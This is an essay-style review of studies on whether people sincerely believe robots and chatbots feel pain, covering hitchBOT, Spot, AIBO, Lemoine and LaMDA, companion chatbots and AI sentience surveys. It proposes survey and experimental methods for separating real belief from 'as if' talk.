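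hitchBOT was a hitchhiking robot the size of a five-year-old, with pool noodles for limbs and a plastic bin for a body. It could talk but not walk, so it relied on strangers for lifts. It crossed Canada in 2014, but in August 2015 vandals destroyed it in Philadelphia, two weeks into a trip across the United States. Fraser, Zeller and colleagues (2019), in *How do we feel when a robot dies?*, analysed 63,632 tweets that mentioned its account, most of them from after its destruction. Words associated with anger were 4.7 times as common afterwards as before, and words associated with sadness 3.6 times.

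The most common strongly negative words included "death" (739 uses), "murder" (413) and "kill" (360). "Hurt" appeared 132 times, and neither "pain" nor "suffering" was among the thirty words listed. So people seem to have been upset mainly that somebody had destroyed hitchBOT, and we can infer little from that about whether they thought it had felt anything.

The tweets also show that people can credit a robot with a personality and have no sympathy for it. One person was pleased that vandals had wrecked hitchBOT because it was "a smug bastard and deserved to die". Another mourned it as if it were laboratory equipment, calling it a successful "experiment in trust". Fraser and colleagues say they don't take such language to show that people believed hitchBOT was alive. They also counted words without their context, so sarcastic references to Philadelphia as "the city of brotherly love" helped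 raise the score for trust.

Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel (2020) recall in *I saw it on YouTube!* that some people apologised directly to hitchBOT. A person wrote the robot's tweets, and its followers were used to addressing it as a character, so an apology could have been part of the pretence. It could also have been sincere, since people talk to the dead at gravesides and believe that the dead once had feelings.

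In 2015 the engineering company Boston Dynamics released a video in which people kicked its dog-like robot Spot to show how well it kept its balance. One viewer tweeted at the company to "stop kicking those poor robots what did they ever do to you". Küster and colleagues quote such tweets only as anecdotes, but they also ran an experiment with similar videos. They showed each of 160 people one video of Spot, the humanoid robot Atlas or a robot vacuum cleaner. In some videos a person struck or pushed Spot or Atlas, and in others the robot just demonstrated what it could do.

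Seeing the robot struck did not raise people's ratings of its capacity for pain or of its mind overall. Yet people who saw Atlas struck thought it deserved more compassion and protection than did people who saw it unharmed. Each group had only about thirty people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect on the pain ratings. The video of Spot unharmed also showed it opening a door, which may have impressed viewers and hidden an effect of the kicking. Still, the result suggests that a video can make people pity a robot without making them more inclined to think it feels pain.

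### Sorting sympathy from jokes and claims

Tolj, Neef and Bruno (2026), in *Sympathy as a Lens for Human–Robot Interaction*, collected 103,413 YouTube comments on videos of people kicking, shoving and insulting robots. One video showed the streamer Kai Cenat and his friends kicking a humanoid robot. The Daily Dot's *‘It’s built like a small child’* (2025) describes the backlash against them. Tolj and colleagues had six computer models label each comment as positive, negative or neutral, and they counted recurring phrases. "Poor robot" was common, but so were references to Skynet, the network that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films.

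Tolj and colleagues conclude that most of the comments express concern for the robots' well-being. Their labels can't show this, because "negative" covered anger and discomfort as well as pity. They also told three of the models to count remarks about robots taking revenge as negative. They treat "stop robot abuse" as explicit sympathy, but the phrase can be sincere or sarcastic. Aliya Barnwell, writing for Digital Trends, describes a "Stop Robot Abuse" website that sold T-shirts with a picture from one of the kicking videos, and she considers it part of a wave of "sarcastic sympathy for robots".

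Two people labelled 900 of the comments and agreed on about three quarters of them, though they only had to choose between positive, negative and neutral. Coding comments by what the writer believes would be harder. A coder could start by asking what each comment commits its writer to.

- Sympathy: one person who saw the video of Spot wrote "I actually felt sorry for this one when it was kicked". This reports the writer's own feeling. The writer added that the robot "looked so dog-like", which explains the pity by the robot's appearance.
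- Joke: many commenters quoted a line from *The Simpsons*, "I, for one, welcome our new overlords". It commits them to nothing about the robot, though a person can make a joke and feel pity too.
- Condemnation: the animal rights group PETA said that most reasonable people find even the idea of such violence inappropriate, but that it wouldn't lose sleep over Spot. Somebody can condemn a kick without thinking that the robot felt it.
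- Literal claim: an invented example would be "It has sensors in its legs, so it really does feel that, and now it'll be scared of him." The writer gives a reason for thinking that the robot feels the kick and draws a conclusion from it.

The replies to a comment would often help more than the comment. If somebody answers "it's just a machine", a joker will probably carry on joking, and a sympathetic viewer may say "I know, but still". Someone who meant the comment literally has a reason to argue. A coder would also need a category for unclear comments, probably a large one. None of the comments that these three groups of researchers quote is a clear claim that a robot felt pain, though there may be some among the thousands they don't quote.

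Discussions among owners contain more talk of minds. For *Hardware companions?* (2003), Batya Friedman and colleagues coded 6,438 posts from online forums about the robot dog AIBO. They found that 60% of the people posting credited AIBO with mental states, and 75% discussed it as a piece of technology. Fraser and colleagues report that only 12% said it had moral standing, such as a right not to be mistreated. If most of these people had believed that AIBO could suffer, we would expect more of them to think it mattered how people treated it. Some may have thought so but had no occasion to mention it. Friedman and colleagues claimed only that AIBO evokes feelings *as if* it were alive, not that owners literally believe it is.

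### Blake Lemoine

A much clearer case is Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who argued that the chatbot LaMDA had feelings. In June 2022 he sent a message titled "LaMDA is sentient" to a Google mailing list of 200 people. Slashdot's *The Google Engineer Who Thinks the Company's AI Has Come to Life*, quoting the Washington Post, reports that he called LaMDA "a sweet kid" and asked his colleagues to look after it while he was away. He also spoke to a representative of a congressional committee and put LaMDA in touch with a lawyer. *Google’s suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022) reports Lemoine's claim that LaMDA had asked him to find a lawyer and that he had only made the introduction.

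Google suspended and later fired him, and called his claims "wholly unfounded". He kept talking about the subject, and Fortune (2023) reports that he compared people's responsibilities towards AI to an owner's responsibilities towards a dog.

Lemoine did much more than put down a mallet. He made the same claim to colleagues and journalists, drew further conclusions from it and lost his job over it. He also found a lawyer for the chatbot, whereas the woman who wept over *An Affair to Remember* would never have sent its heroine a sympathy card. He had raised his concerns inside Google before he went public, which makes it less likely that he was seeking publicity. The simplest explanation of what he did is that he believed what he said.

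He also knew that LaMDA was a computer program. According to Fox Business' *Google fires employee, a Christian mystic*, he said that if he hadn't known this, he would have taken it for a child of seven or eight who happened to know physics. So people who know that something is a machine may still believe it has feelings. That could be true of AIBO's owners, who were fully aware that their dog was a robot.

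It is less clear whether Lemoine believed LaMDA could feel pain. He thought it had become a person and that Google should ask for its consent before experimenting on it. But consent and legal representation protect someone's wishes, and he could have thought LaMDA had wishes without thinking it could feel pain.

Lemoine also came to his belief differently from the people Scheutz and Darling describe, who respond automatically to a face, a movement or a tone of voice. He said that several conversations with LaMDA had convinced him, and TechTarget reports that he reached his view over several months and based it on his spiritual beliefs. His case shows that a person can consciously believe that a machine has feelings, but not that many people do, or that the people who hesitate over a toy robot believe it for a few seconds.

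### People with chatbot companions

Conversation alone does not seem to be enough to make people believe that a chatbot has feelings, even among those who talk to one often. In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 202 people who had used ChatGPT or Replika, an app that its makers market as a companion, for more than three hours a week for at least a month, and interviewed 30 heavy users. Participants became deeply attached to the chatbots but denied that they had "real" human qualities such as sentience.

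Replika's design shows how someone could do both. Users choose the companion's name and appearance, decide whether it is a friend or a romantic partner, and can create several characters. Someone who has made these choices has good reason to think of the result as a character, even though she doesn't write its replies. She may also find the conversations comforting whether or not her companion feels anything.

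The denials have the same weaknesses as denials about robots. Manoli and colleagues note that people often react badly when they learn of someone's relationship with a Replika, and that users hesitate to mention it. A user who is embarrassed about her attachment has a further reason not to say that the chatbot loves her back. The word "real" is also ambiguous, because a user might deny that a chatbot has real human feelings and still think it has feelings of some other kind. Coghlan's caution about what chatbot users mean therefore also applies to their denials.

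Intense attachment to a machine doesn't show that people believe it can feel, either. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users complained that the company temporarily restored it. But television viewers also campaign to save a series because they will miss the characters. Objections that the withdrawal was bad for GPT-4o itself would be better evidence of belief.

Fortune (2026) reports growing concern that some people are becoming convinced their chatbots are sentient and conscious, a claim most AI researchers dispute. Lemoine is therefore not unique, but such reports don't show how common this belief is.

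### What survey respondents say

The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, has surveyed people in the United States about feeling in machines since 2021. Its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey defines sentience as the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports the answers of two groups from November and December 2024. One was a nationally representative sample of 1,099 adults, and the other was 1,510 adults from Prolific, a website many researchers use to recruit participants.

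| Question | Sample | Yes | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do sentient robots or AIs exist? | National | 17% | 45% | 38% |
| Do sentient robots or AIs exist? | Prolific | 11% | 64% | 25% |
| Are sentient robots or AIs possible? | National | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| Are sentient robots or AIs possible? | Prolific | 41% | 25% | 34% |

These figures depend heavily on the option to answer "not sure". Suppose the national sample had been forced to say yes or no about whether sentient AIs exist. If the unsure people had split in the same proportions as everyone else, 27% would have said yes. If they had all said yes, the figure would have been 55%. The same opinions could therefore appear to be a minority view or a majority view. About half of the people who saw the robot Ray said it had a mind, perhaps partly because they had to answer yes or no.

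The question was also about robots and AIs in general, so a person could say that sentient AIs exist because she suspects some laboratory of hiding one. Anyone who thinks that ChatGPT is sentient should also say that sentient AIs exist. If people answer consistently, then, 17% is an upper limit on the share who think that any particular chatbot they had used is sentient. They may not be so consistent, since several of the robot studies suggest that people credit a particular machine with more than they credit machines in general.

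The AIMS results give a different impression when respondents rate, from 0 to 100, how far current robots and AIs can think analytically, be rational, experience emotions and have feelings. The average was 45.6 in the national sample and 40.6 in the Prolific sample. As with the Awareness Attribution Scale, respondents can firmly deny that machines feel and still have an average near the middle. Someone who gave 90 to both thinking items and 0 to both feeling items would average 45.

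None of these questions is about pain. The definition of sentience mentions suffering, but respondents may not keep it in mind, and in science fiction a "sentient" machine is often just one that is intelligent and self-aware. Others may think a chatbot can be sad or lonely but can't feel pain because it has no body. The robot Jimmy got low pain ratings, so a poll only about pain might get fewer yes answers than AIMS did. Careless answers could also make up a noticeable part of shares as small as 11% or 17%.

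The answers are two years old, and people have since had time to become familiar with much more capable chatbots. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that the Sentience Institute ran the AIMS survey again in 2025, but it doesn't give the new figures for belief in sentient AI.

### Belief and support for protection

Someone who believes that a machine can suffer should care more about how people treat it. Researchers often ask about this in surveys, but many of the questions are hypothetical. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports that in 2023, 71% of AIMS respondents agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, and 38% supported legal rights for them. A person can hold both views while being certain that no AI will ever be sentient.

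In 2024, 66% of the national sample also supported a ban on developing sentient AI, although only 35% said yes when asked whether it was possible. Supporters of a ban may be worried about what such an AI would do to humans, so their answers don't show concern for its welfare either.

More people in the national sample than in the other sample said that sentient AIs exist. The national sample also expressed more moral concern for AI, even after Pauketat and colleagues adjusted for demographic differences. We would expect this if people who believe AIs are sentient were more protective of them. But the samples differed in many ways, and the comparison doesn't show that the people who said yes were the ones who felt concerned. To show that, we would need to compare people who said yes with people in the same sample who said no.

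People can also support protecting a machine without believing that it feels. In *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis asked 1,163 people how wrong it would be to harm various imaginary AIs. They randomly varied 11 features, including the AI's body, its language abilities and how far it tried to avoid damage. The two that mattered most were whether it could express emotions and make moral judgments. They deliberately described what each AI did and left open whether it had any inner states. Participants may have inferred that an AI that expressed emotions also had them, or they may have disliked the idea of harming something that showed distress.

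### Whether chatbots weaken the as-if reading

Ruth could see throughout that the thing on the table was a machine, but a chatbot has no visible motors, and its replies are text on a screen, which is also how many people hear from their friends. So a user has fewer reminders that it is a machine, though she may be fully aware of it.

Chatbots can also make statements. "I'm frightened" can be true or false, unlike a squeal, which portrays pain, and we often believe people are frightened just because they tell us. Someone who relies on a chatbot's answers about medicines or train times may find it natural to rely on its statements about itself. If she asks what the fear is like, it will give an answer that fits the conversation. As Coghlan points out, puppets can answer back too. But the audience knows that the puppeteer is supplying the words, whereas a chatbot's user can't attribute each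 sentence to a human author.

These differences help explain how someone could come to believe that a chatbot has feelings, but the evidence suggests that most people who talk to chatbots don't believe it. The heavy users in Manoli's study generally denied that their chatbots were sentient. In the AIMS survey, 64% of the Prolific sample had talked to a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the national sample, yet a smaller share of the Prolific sample said that sentient AIs exist. The two samples differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that talking to an AI makes people more sceptical, but it is evidence against the idea that conversation usually leads to belief.

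Because a chatbot has no body, people are also less likely to believe that it feels pain. When they watch someone kick Spot, they can see where it might hurt. A user who thinks her chatbot has feelings is more likely to have loneliness or fear in mind than pain.

Chatbots therefore weaken the as-if reading mainly as a default assumption. When a viewer writes "Poor Spot!", we have little reason to think she believes the robot was hurt. When someone says after months of conversation that her chatbot is lonely, we have to seriously consider that she may mean it, and we can often learn more from what she does than from the remark. She was probably describing a character if she closes the app and doesn't think about it until the next day, but if she cancels a holiday so that the chatbot won't be left alone, she probably believes it would mind.

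## Tests that could tell belief from "as if" talk

Some people who say that a robot feels pain believe it and others don't, so how strongly a yes indicates belief depends on how many there are of each. Suppose that 40 out of 1,000 people believe that a certain robot feels pain, and researchers ask all 1,000 whether it does. Of the 40 believers, 36 say yes. Of the other 960 people, 96 also say yes, because they are describing a character, mean that the robot registers damage, or clicked without reading the question. In total, 132 people say yes, but only 36 of them, or about 27%, believe it.

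A yes still raises the chance that a person believes the robot feels pain from 4% to 27%. Only four of the 868 people who say no believe it, but that is mainly because so few people believe it at all. Someone who guessed "doesn't believe it" for everybody, without asking, would be right 96% of the time.

Other figures give very different results.

| Share who believe | Believers who say yes | Non-believers who say yes | Everyone who says yes | Believers among those who say yes | Believers among those who say no |
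|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 90% | 10% | 13.2% | 27% | 0.5% |
| 4% | 90% | 1% | 4.6% | 79% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 90% | 10% | 42% | 86% | 7% |
| 40% | 20% | 10% | 14% | 57% | 37% |

A yes is good evidence of belief if non-believers hardly ever say yes, or if belief is common anyway. A no is good evidence of non-belief if believers hardly ever say no, or if belief is rare. In the bottom row, most believers say no, perhaps because they are embarrassed or their belief is unconscious, and more than a third of the people who say no are believers.

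The top and bottom rows would look almost the same in a poll, with 13% and 14% saying yes, though the bottom row has ten times as many believers. Asking more people wouldn't help tell them apart. Researchers need to find out how often believers and non-believers give each answer, or find questions that the two groups answer more differently.

### "Really, or in a manner of speaking?"

The simplest remedy is to ask people who say yes what they meant. Ruth's experimenter could have followed "It's hurting" with a choice of answers:

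- It really felt pain, as an animal would.
- It felt something, but not what an animal feels.
- It acted as if it was in pain, but it felt nothing.
- I don't know whether it felt anything.

In the invented example, suppose 30 of the 36 believers who said yes choose one of the first two answers, and so do 10 of the 96 non-believers who said yes. Believers would then make up three quarters of the people who still say the robot felt something, compared with about a quarter of those who first said yes. This only works if people don't make the same mistakes on both questions. Someone who clicked "yes" without reading may also click the top answer without reading.

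Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested whether people mean it literally when they say a robot knows something. Their 513 participants read about Jarvis, who spreads a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot, depending on the version. Participants rated how far they agreed that Jarvis knew about the pollution, "knew" about it in quotation marks, had information about it, or was aware of it. Stuart and Kneer expected that when Jarvis was a robot, people would agree more with the quoted "knew" or "had information" than with plain "knew". They found no sign of this, and concluded that people aren't speaking only metaphorically when they say a robot knows something.

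This conclusion is doubtful because people were as ready to say that a company knew something as that a human did, and presumably few of them think a company has experiences. When Jarvis did know something, participants had also been told so outright and only had to repeat it. And since they rated all four statements, someone who preferred the cautious wording could still agree with the bolder one. A version about pain should leave open whether the robot feels anything and make people choose between the statements.

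People can use "really" even when they are talking about what is true within a story. A filmgoer may ask whether the hero *really* loves his wife or is only after her money. To avoid this reading, the experimenter could say "leaving aside what it was acting out" before asking her question. She should also ask right after the machine squeals, because a brief belief may be gone an hour later.

### What else follows

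Someone who believes that a robot is in pain should draw further conclusions, and researchers can ask about these without using the word "really". Suppose a machine keeps tapping the leg of Ruth's robot, and Ruth answers these questions:

1. Would a painkiller help?
2. If everybody leaves the room, does it still hurt?
3. If someone turns off the loudspeaker, does it hurt any less?
4. If someone plays the squeal without touching the robot, is it in pain?
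5. Before a technician replaces the leg, should she disconnect the damage sensor for the robot's sake?

Ruth could believe that the robot is in pain and still answer no to the painkiller question, because the robot has no blood to carry the drug. The empty-room question is a better test, but someone who is only describing a character could also answer yes, just as readers assume that a prisoner in a novel goes on suffering between chapters.

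The last three questions connect the pain to the machinery. On Clark and Fischer's account, people distinguish the character from the machine, so someone describing the character has no obvious reason to care about a sensor. A believer thinks the machine itself is hurting, so should care whether the sensor is connected but not whether the loudspeaker is. An engineer who uses "pain" for a sensor reading would give many of the same answers, but she should be reluctant to accept the phrase "for the robot's sake".

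One answer is weak evidence of belief, because people can make up an opinion on the spot. A consistent set of answers is harder to give without holding the belief, although a person with a good imagination could do it. None of the robot experiments described so far included a set of questions like this.

### Choices that cost something

Someone can say a machine feels pain without believing it, so researchers have also offered people money to hurt one. In *Moral Concern for AI*, 498 Americans played a three-round game with the chatbot GPT-4o. In each round they could harm it for a small bonus or spare it. It vividly simulated suffering if harmed and thanked them if spared. On average they harmed it in 1.4 of the three rounds, and they became less willing to do so as the game went on. People who scored higher on selfishness and psychopathy were more willing to harm it.

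The participants were generally sceptical that AIs can suffer, so giving up money for the chatbot's benefit isn't clear evidence that they believed it could. An earlier version of the game, *Reluctance to Harm AI*, had 394 participants. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) attributes a study of this kind to Allen and Caviola and reports that people harmed the AI in about 1.8 of three rounds, though they didn't see it as sentient. Many said that harming it was "just wrong" or would reflect bad character. They may also have wanted to avoid reading a long description of agony, which most people would give up a few cents to do.

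A better test would remove as many other reasons for helping the robot as possible. Suppose the experimenter tells Ruth that a machine will tap the robot's leg all night in a locked, soundproof room, and that the laboratory will scrap the robot in the morning. She can have the tapping stopped for £1 of her fee, and nobody will know what she chose. Paying wouldn't spare her an unpleasant noise, save a valuable object or impress anyone. If she pays, she probably thinks there is at least some chance that the robot would suffer, though she may also be paying because she dislikes the thought of being someone who allowed it.

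Varying the price would help identify people who are unsure. If Ruth would pay £50 to spare a dog such a night, and thinks there is one chance in fifty that the robot would suffer as much, then on Sebo's principle she should pay up to £1 for the robot. If she were certain it would suffer that much, she should pay far more. Few people are that consistent, but a group of people who would pay pennies but not pounds would seem to be unsure that the robot suffers.

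### Paying for candour

Political scientists have a similar problem, since people may not believe what they say in surveys. A voter might say that the economy did badly under the other party to support his own side, which researchers call expressive responding. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, tested for it by paying for correct answers to factual questions. In one experiment, Democrats' and Republicans' answers differed by an average of 11.8% of the scale. The gap fell to 5.3% when each correct answer earned an entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate. In another experiment, paying for correct answers reduced the gap from 14.5% to 5.8%, and paying for "don't know" as well reduced it to 2.8%.

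*Expressive Survey Responding* (2022), a review of this research, cautions against concluding that much of the disagreement was insincere. The payments didn't make answers more accurate, and people who chose "don't know" for money might otherwise have given a sincere guess. Later studies of more heated disputes found that payment narrowed the gaps by only about a third, and had no effect on the gaps over COVID-19.

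Paying people for correct answers is harder when the question is whether a robot feels pain, because nobody can check the answer. If participants and researchers don't agree on how to settle the question, participants may give the answer they think the researchers believe. Someone who believes the robot feels pain, but expects the researchers to disagree, would then have a financial reason to deny it.

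Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, avoided this problem when they studied the claim that fraud decided the 2020 American election. Some people who made the claim also predicted that Donald Trump would soon be back in power, which could be checked later. In November 2020, 26.6% of Republicans predicted that he would be president after inauguration day in January, and 20.9% chose a lottery ticket that could win only if he was. In July 2021, 14.9% of one group predicted that he would return by the end of August, and 14.5% of another group bet on it. Graham and Yair concluded that most of these people meant what they said.

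There is no such bet for robot pain, because people who disagree about whether Ruth's robot feels the mallet can agree about everything it will do next, such as squeal and draw in its legs. They could bet on what most neuroscientists will say about robot pain in ten years, but that would measure what they expect of neuroscientists rather than what they believe about the robot.

Graham and Yair also used methods that don't need a correct answer.

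- An honesty request: some people read a note asking them to set their feelings aside and say what they believed to be true. It made no significant difference.
- A list experiment: people said how many statements on a list they agreed with, without saying which. Only some lists included the claim about fraud, so the difference between the average counts gives the share who agree with it. The estimate for Republicans was 52.7%, against 55.0% when researchers asked directly.
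- A separate outlet: some people first said whether electing Joe Biden was the right or wrong decision, so that they didn't need the fraud question to express disappointment. This made no significant difference either.

A list experiment could help people report a belief in robot pain that they are embarrassed to admit, but its estimates are imprecise. In one list experiment with about 2,000 Republicans, the margin of error was nearly nine percentage points either way, so a study of that size couldn't distinguish a 4% rate of belief from zero.

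Giving people a separate outlet for their other reactions is a more promising test. Graham and Yair give the example of a diner who had good food but terrible service, and who may mark down the food to complain about the waiter if a survey asks only about the food. Similarly, someone who reads that Dr Richardson stabbed George may agree that George feels pain because the survey offers no other way to condemn the stabbing or express pity. Researchers could have half the participants first rate how cruel Richardson was, how sorry they felt for George and how lifelike the robot seemed. If those participants then gave lower pain ratings than the rest, some of the rest must have been using the pain question to express something else.

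These methods are more limited for robots than for elections. Political scientists define an expressive answer as one that misrepresents what the person privately thinks. A person who says "it's hurting" about a character isn't misrepresenting anything, so a request to be honest gives her no reason to change her answer. If asking people to be honest didn't change what they say about robots, that would be evidence against deliberate exaggeration but not against the as-if reading.

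People can sincerely believe something without being confident in it. Graham and Yair found that about half of the people who endorsed the fraud claim were confident it was true, while the rest only thought it likely. A study of robot pain should ask people whether they mean what they say and how likely they think it is, from 0 to 100, that the robot feels pain.

### Asking again later

A researcher could telephone Ruth a week later and ask, "When you hit the robot, did it feel anything?" If she says yes when she is away from the robot and can't hear it squeal, she is unlikely to still be engrossed. In Graham and Yair's study, confident belief in the fraud claim was stable over time, unlike most false political beliefs that researchers measure.

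We would learn less from a no, because Ruth may never have believed it or may have believed it only briefly. A researcher who had also asked her on the spot could compare the answers. If she chose "it really felt pain" on the day and "it felt nothing" a week later, she has changed her mind about the event, and the researcher should ask why. If she chose "it acted as if it was in pain" both times, her view hasn't changed.

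People may repeat an earlier answer just because they remember it, a problem that also affected the short reflection test by Thellman and colleagues. Waiting longer before asking again and changing the wording would help. Unprompted signs of belief, such as Ruth asking what happened to the robot, would also help.

### Opening up the robot

Another test is to show people how the machine works. The experimenter opens Ruth's robot, points out the sensor and the recording, and sets off the squeal by pressing a switch. This gives anyone who believed that the squeal came from pain a reason to doubt it, and they may be surprised and perhaps relieved. People who were talking about a character learn how the squeal is produced, but they have no such belief to revise.

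After the demonstration about the squeal, the experimenter should ask "Did anything you just saw surprise you?" before asking about pain again. Otherwise people will take the demonstration as a hint and say that the robot feels nothing because an expert has just implied it. Some participants could instead watch a demonstration of equal length about how the robot steers. If they changed their answers just as often as the others, the information about the squeal wasn't the reason.

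After the demonstration, a person who still says the robot hurts may firmly believe it or may be continuing the game. Learning how nerves work doesn't persuade people that dogs feel nothing, so a believer might treat the sensor as part of how the robot feels pain. The children who still thought Cog was alive after controlling it themselves may have reasoned this way. Pity that survives the demonstration is weaker evidence of belief than a considered answer, because an alief would survive it too.

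### Puppets, films and animals

All these tests need something to compare the robot with. An ideal study would give one group Ruth's robot, a second group a puppet with the same body and squeal, worked by a puppeteer in full view, and a third group a film of the robot. A fourth group would watch a vet treat a dog with an injured paw, then answer the same questions about the dog.

Answers about the puppet and the dog would also supply the missing figures in the error model. Hardly anyone believes that a puppet feels pain, so the share who say it does estimates how often non-believers say yes. The share who say a dog feels pain estimates how often believers say yes, because nearly everyone believes it does. If 10% say yes about the puppet, 90% about the dog and 13.2% about the robot, the estimated share who believe the robot feels pain is (13.2 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10), or 4%.

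This estimate assumes that people make the same mistakes about robots as about puppets and dogs, and it is sensitive to that assumption. If 12% of non-believers say yes about the robot instead of 10%, the estimate falls to about 1.5%. Embarrassment could also make believers deny a robot's pain more often than a dog's. Still, if the robot got no more yes answers than the puppet, the test would give no sign that anyone believed the robot felt pain.

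Political scientists have used a question with an obvious answer in much the same way. *Expressive Survey Responding* describes how Schaffner and Luks showed people photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's inauguration in 2009 and Trump's in 2017, and asked which crowd was larger. Fifteen per cent of Trump voters chose the plainly smaller one, compared with 2% of Clinton voters and 3% of nonvoters. The difference gives a rough idea of how many people will support their side by saying something they can see is false.

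### Checking for demand characteristics

Demand characteristics, the cues participants use to guess what researchers expect, can lead people in robot studies either to say that a robot feels pain or to deny it. Giving the robot a name, a sad backstory and a squeal suggests that the researchers want people to treat it as a creature. But if an experimenter in a lab coat asks "Did it feel anything?", a participant may think the sensible answer is "Of course not."

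Researchers can check for this in several ways:

- Ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about, and see whether those who guessed answered differently. This works best if the question comes before any explanation of the study.
- Describe the procedure to a separate group who never meet the robot, and ask how they think participants are supposed to respond. If their guesses match the real results, expectation could explain them.
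- Tell some participants that most people think the robot feels pain, and others that most people think it doesn't. If the answers move a lot, they are easy to influence.
- Have someone with no apparent connection to the study ask about the robot later, among questions on other subjects.

None of these checks is perfect. People may not admit that they guessed, and a group that correctly predicts the results may simply know how people react to squealing toys. The tests can also push people toward an answer. Offering "in a manner of speaking" as an option suggests that sensible people choose it, so researchers should try different wordings and vary the order of the answers.

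### What each reading predicts

The table shows what we should expect from Ruth on each of the four readings.

| Test | She believed it | She believed it without knowing | She spoke as if | She was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up on the spot | "It really felt pain" | A sincere no | "It acted as if it was in pain" | "I don't know" |
| Inference questions | Ties the pain to the sensor, not the sound | Denies the pain, but acts on such conclusions | Answers as she would for a puppet | "If it feels anything, then yes" |
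| The locked room | Pays, even at a high price | Pays and gives another reason | Pays no more than for a puppet | Pays if it is cheap |
| A week later | Says that it hurt, unless the belief was brief | Still says no | Says no and takes nothing back | Still unsure |
| Seeing the mechanism | Surprise, and perhaps relief | Gentler or rougher handling afterwards, with no reason given | Nothing important to learn | A change in how likely she thinks pain is |
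| Comparison | Like the dog | Answers like the puppet, choices like the dog | Like the puppet | Somewhere between |

Unconscious belief is the hardest to test because Ruth would give the same answers if she were only talking as if the robot felt pain. Only her choices could reveal it, and paying for the locked room once wouldn't be enough. She would also have to protect the robot in other ways, such as choosing the padded box, and do none of this for the puppet.

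The as-if reading would be hard to defend if many people said on the spot that the robot really felt pain but called the puppet's pain acting, paid to stop the tapping in the locked room for the robot but not for an identical puppet, and were surprised to find that the squeal was a recording. Its defenders could still say that people were playing a more absorbing game with the robot. But they would have to explain why someone would pay to protect a character in a room where nobody, including the payer, would ever see what happened to it.
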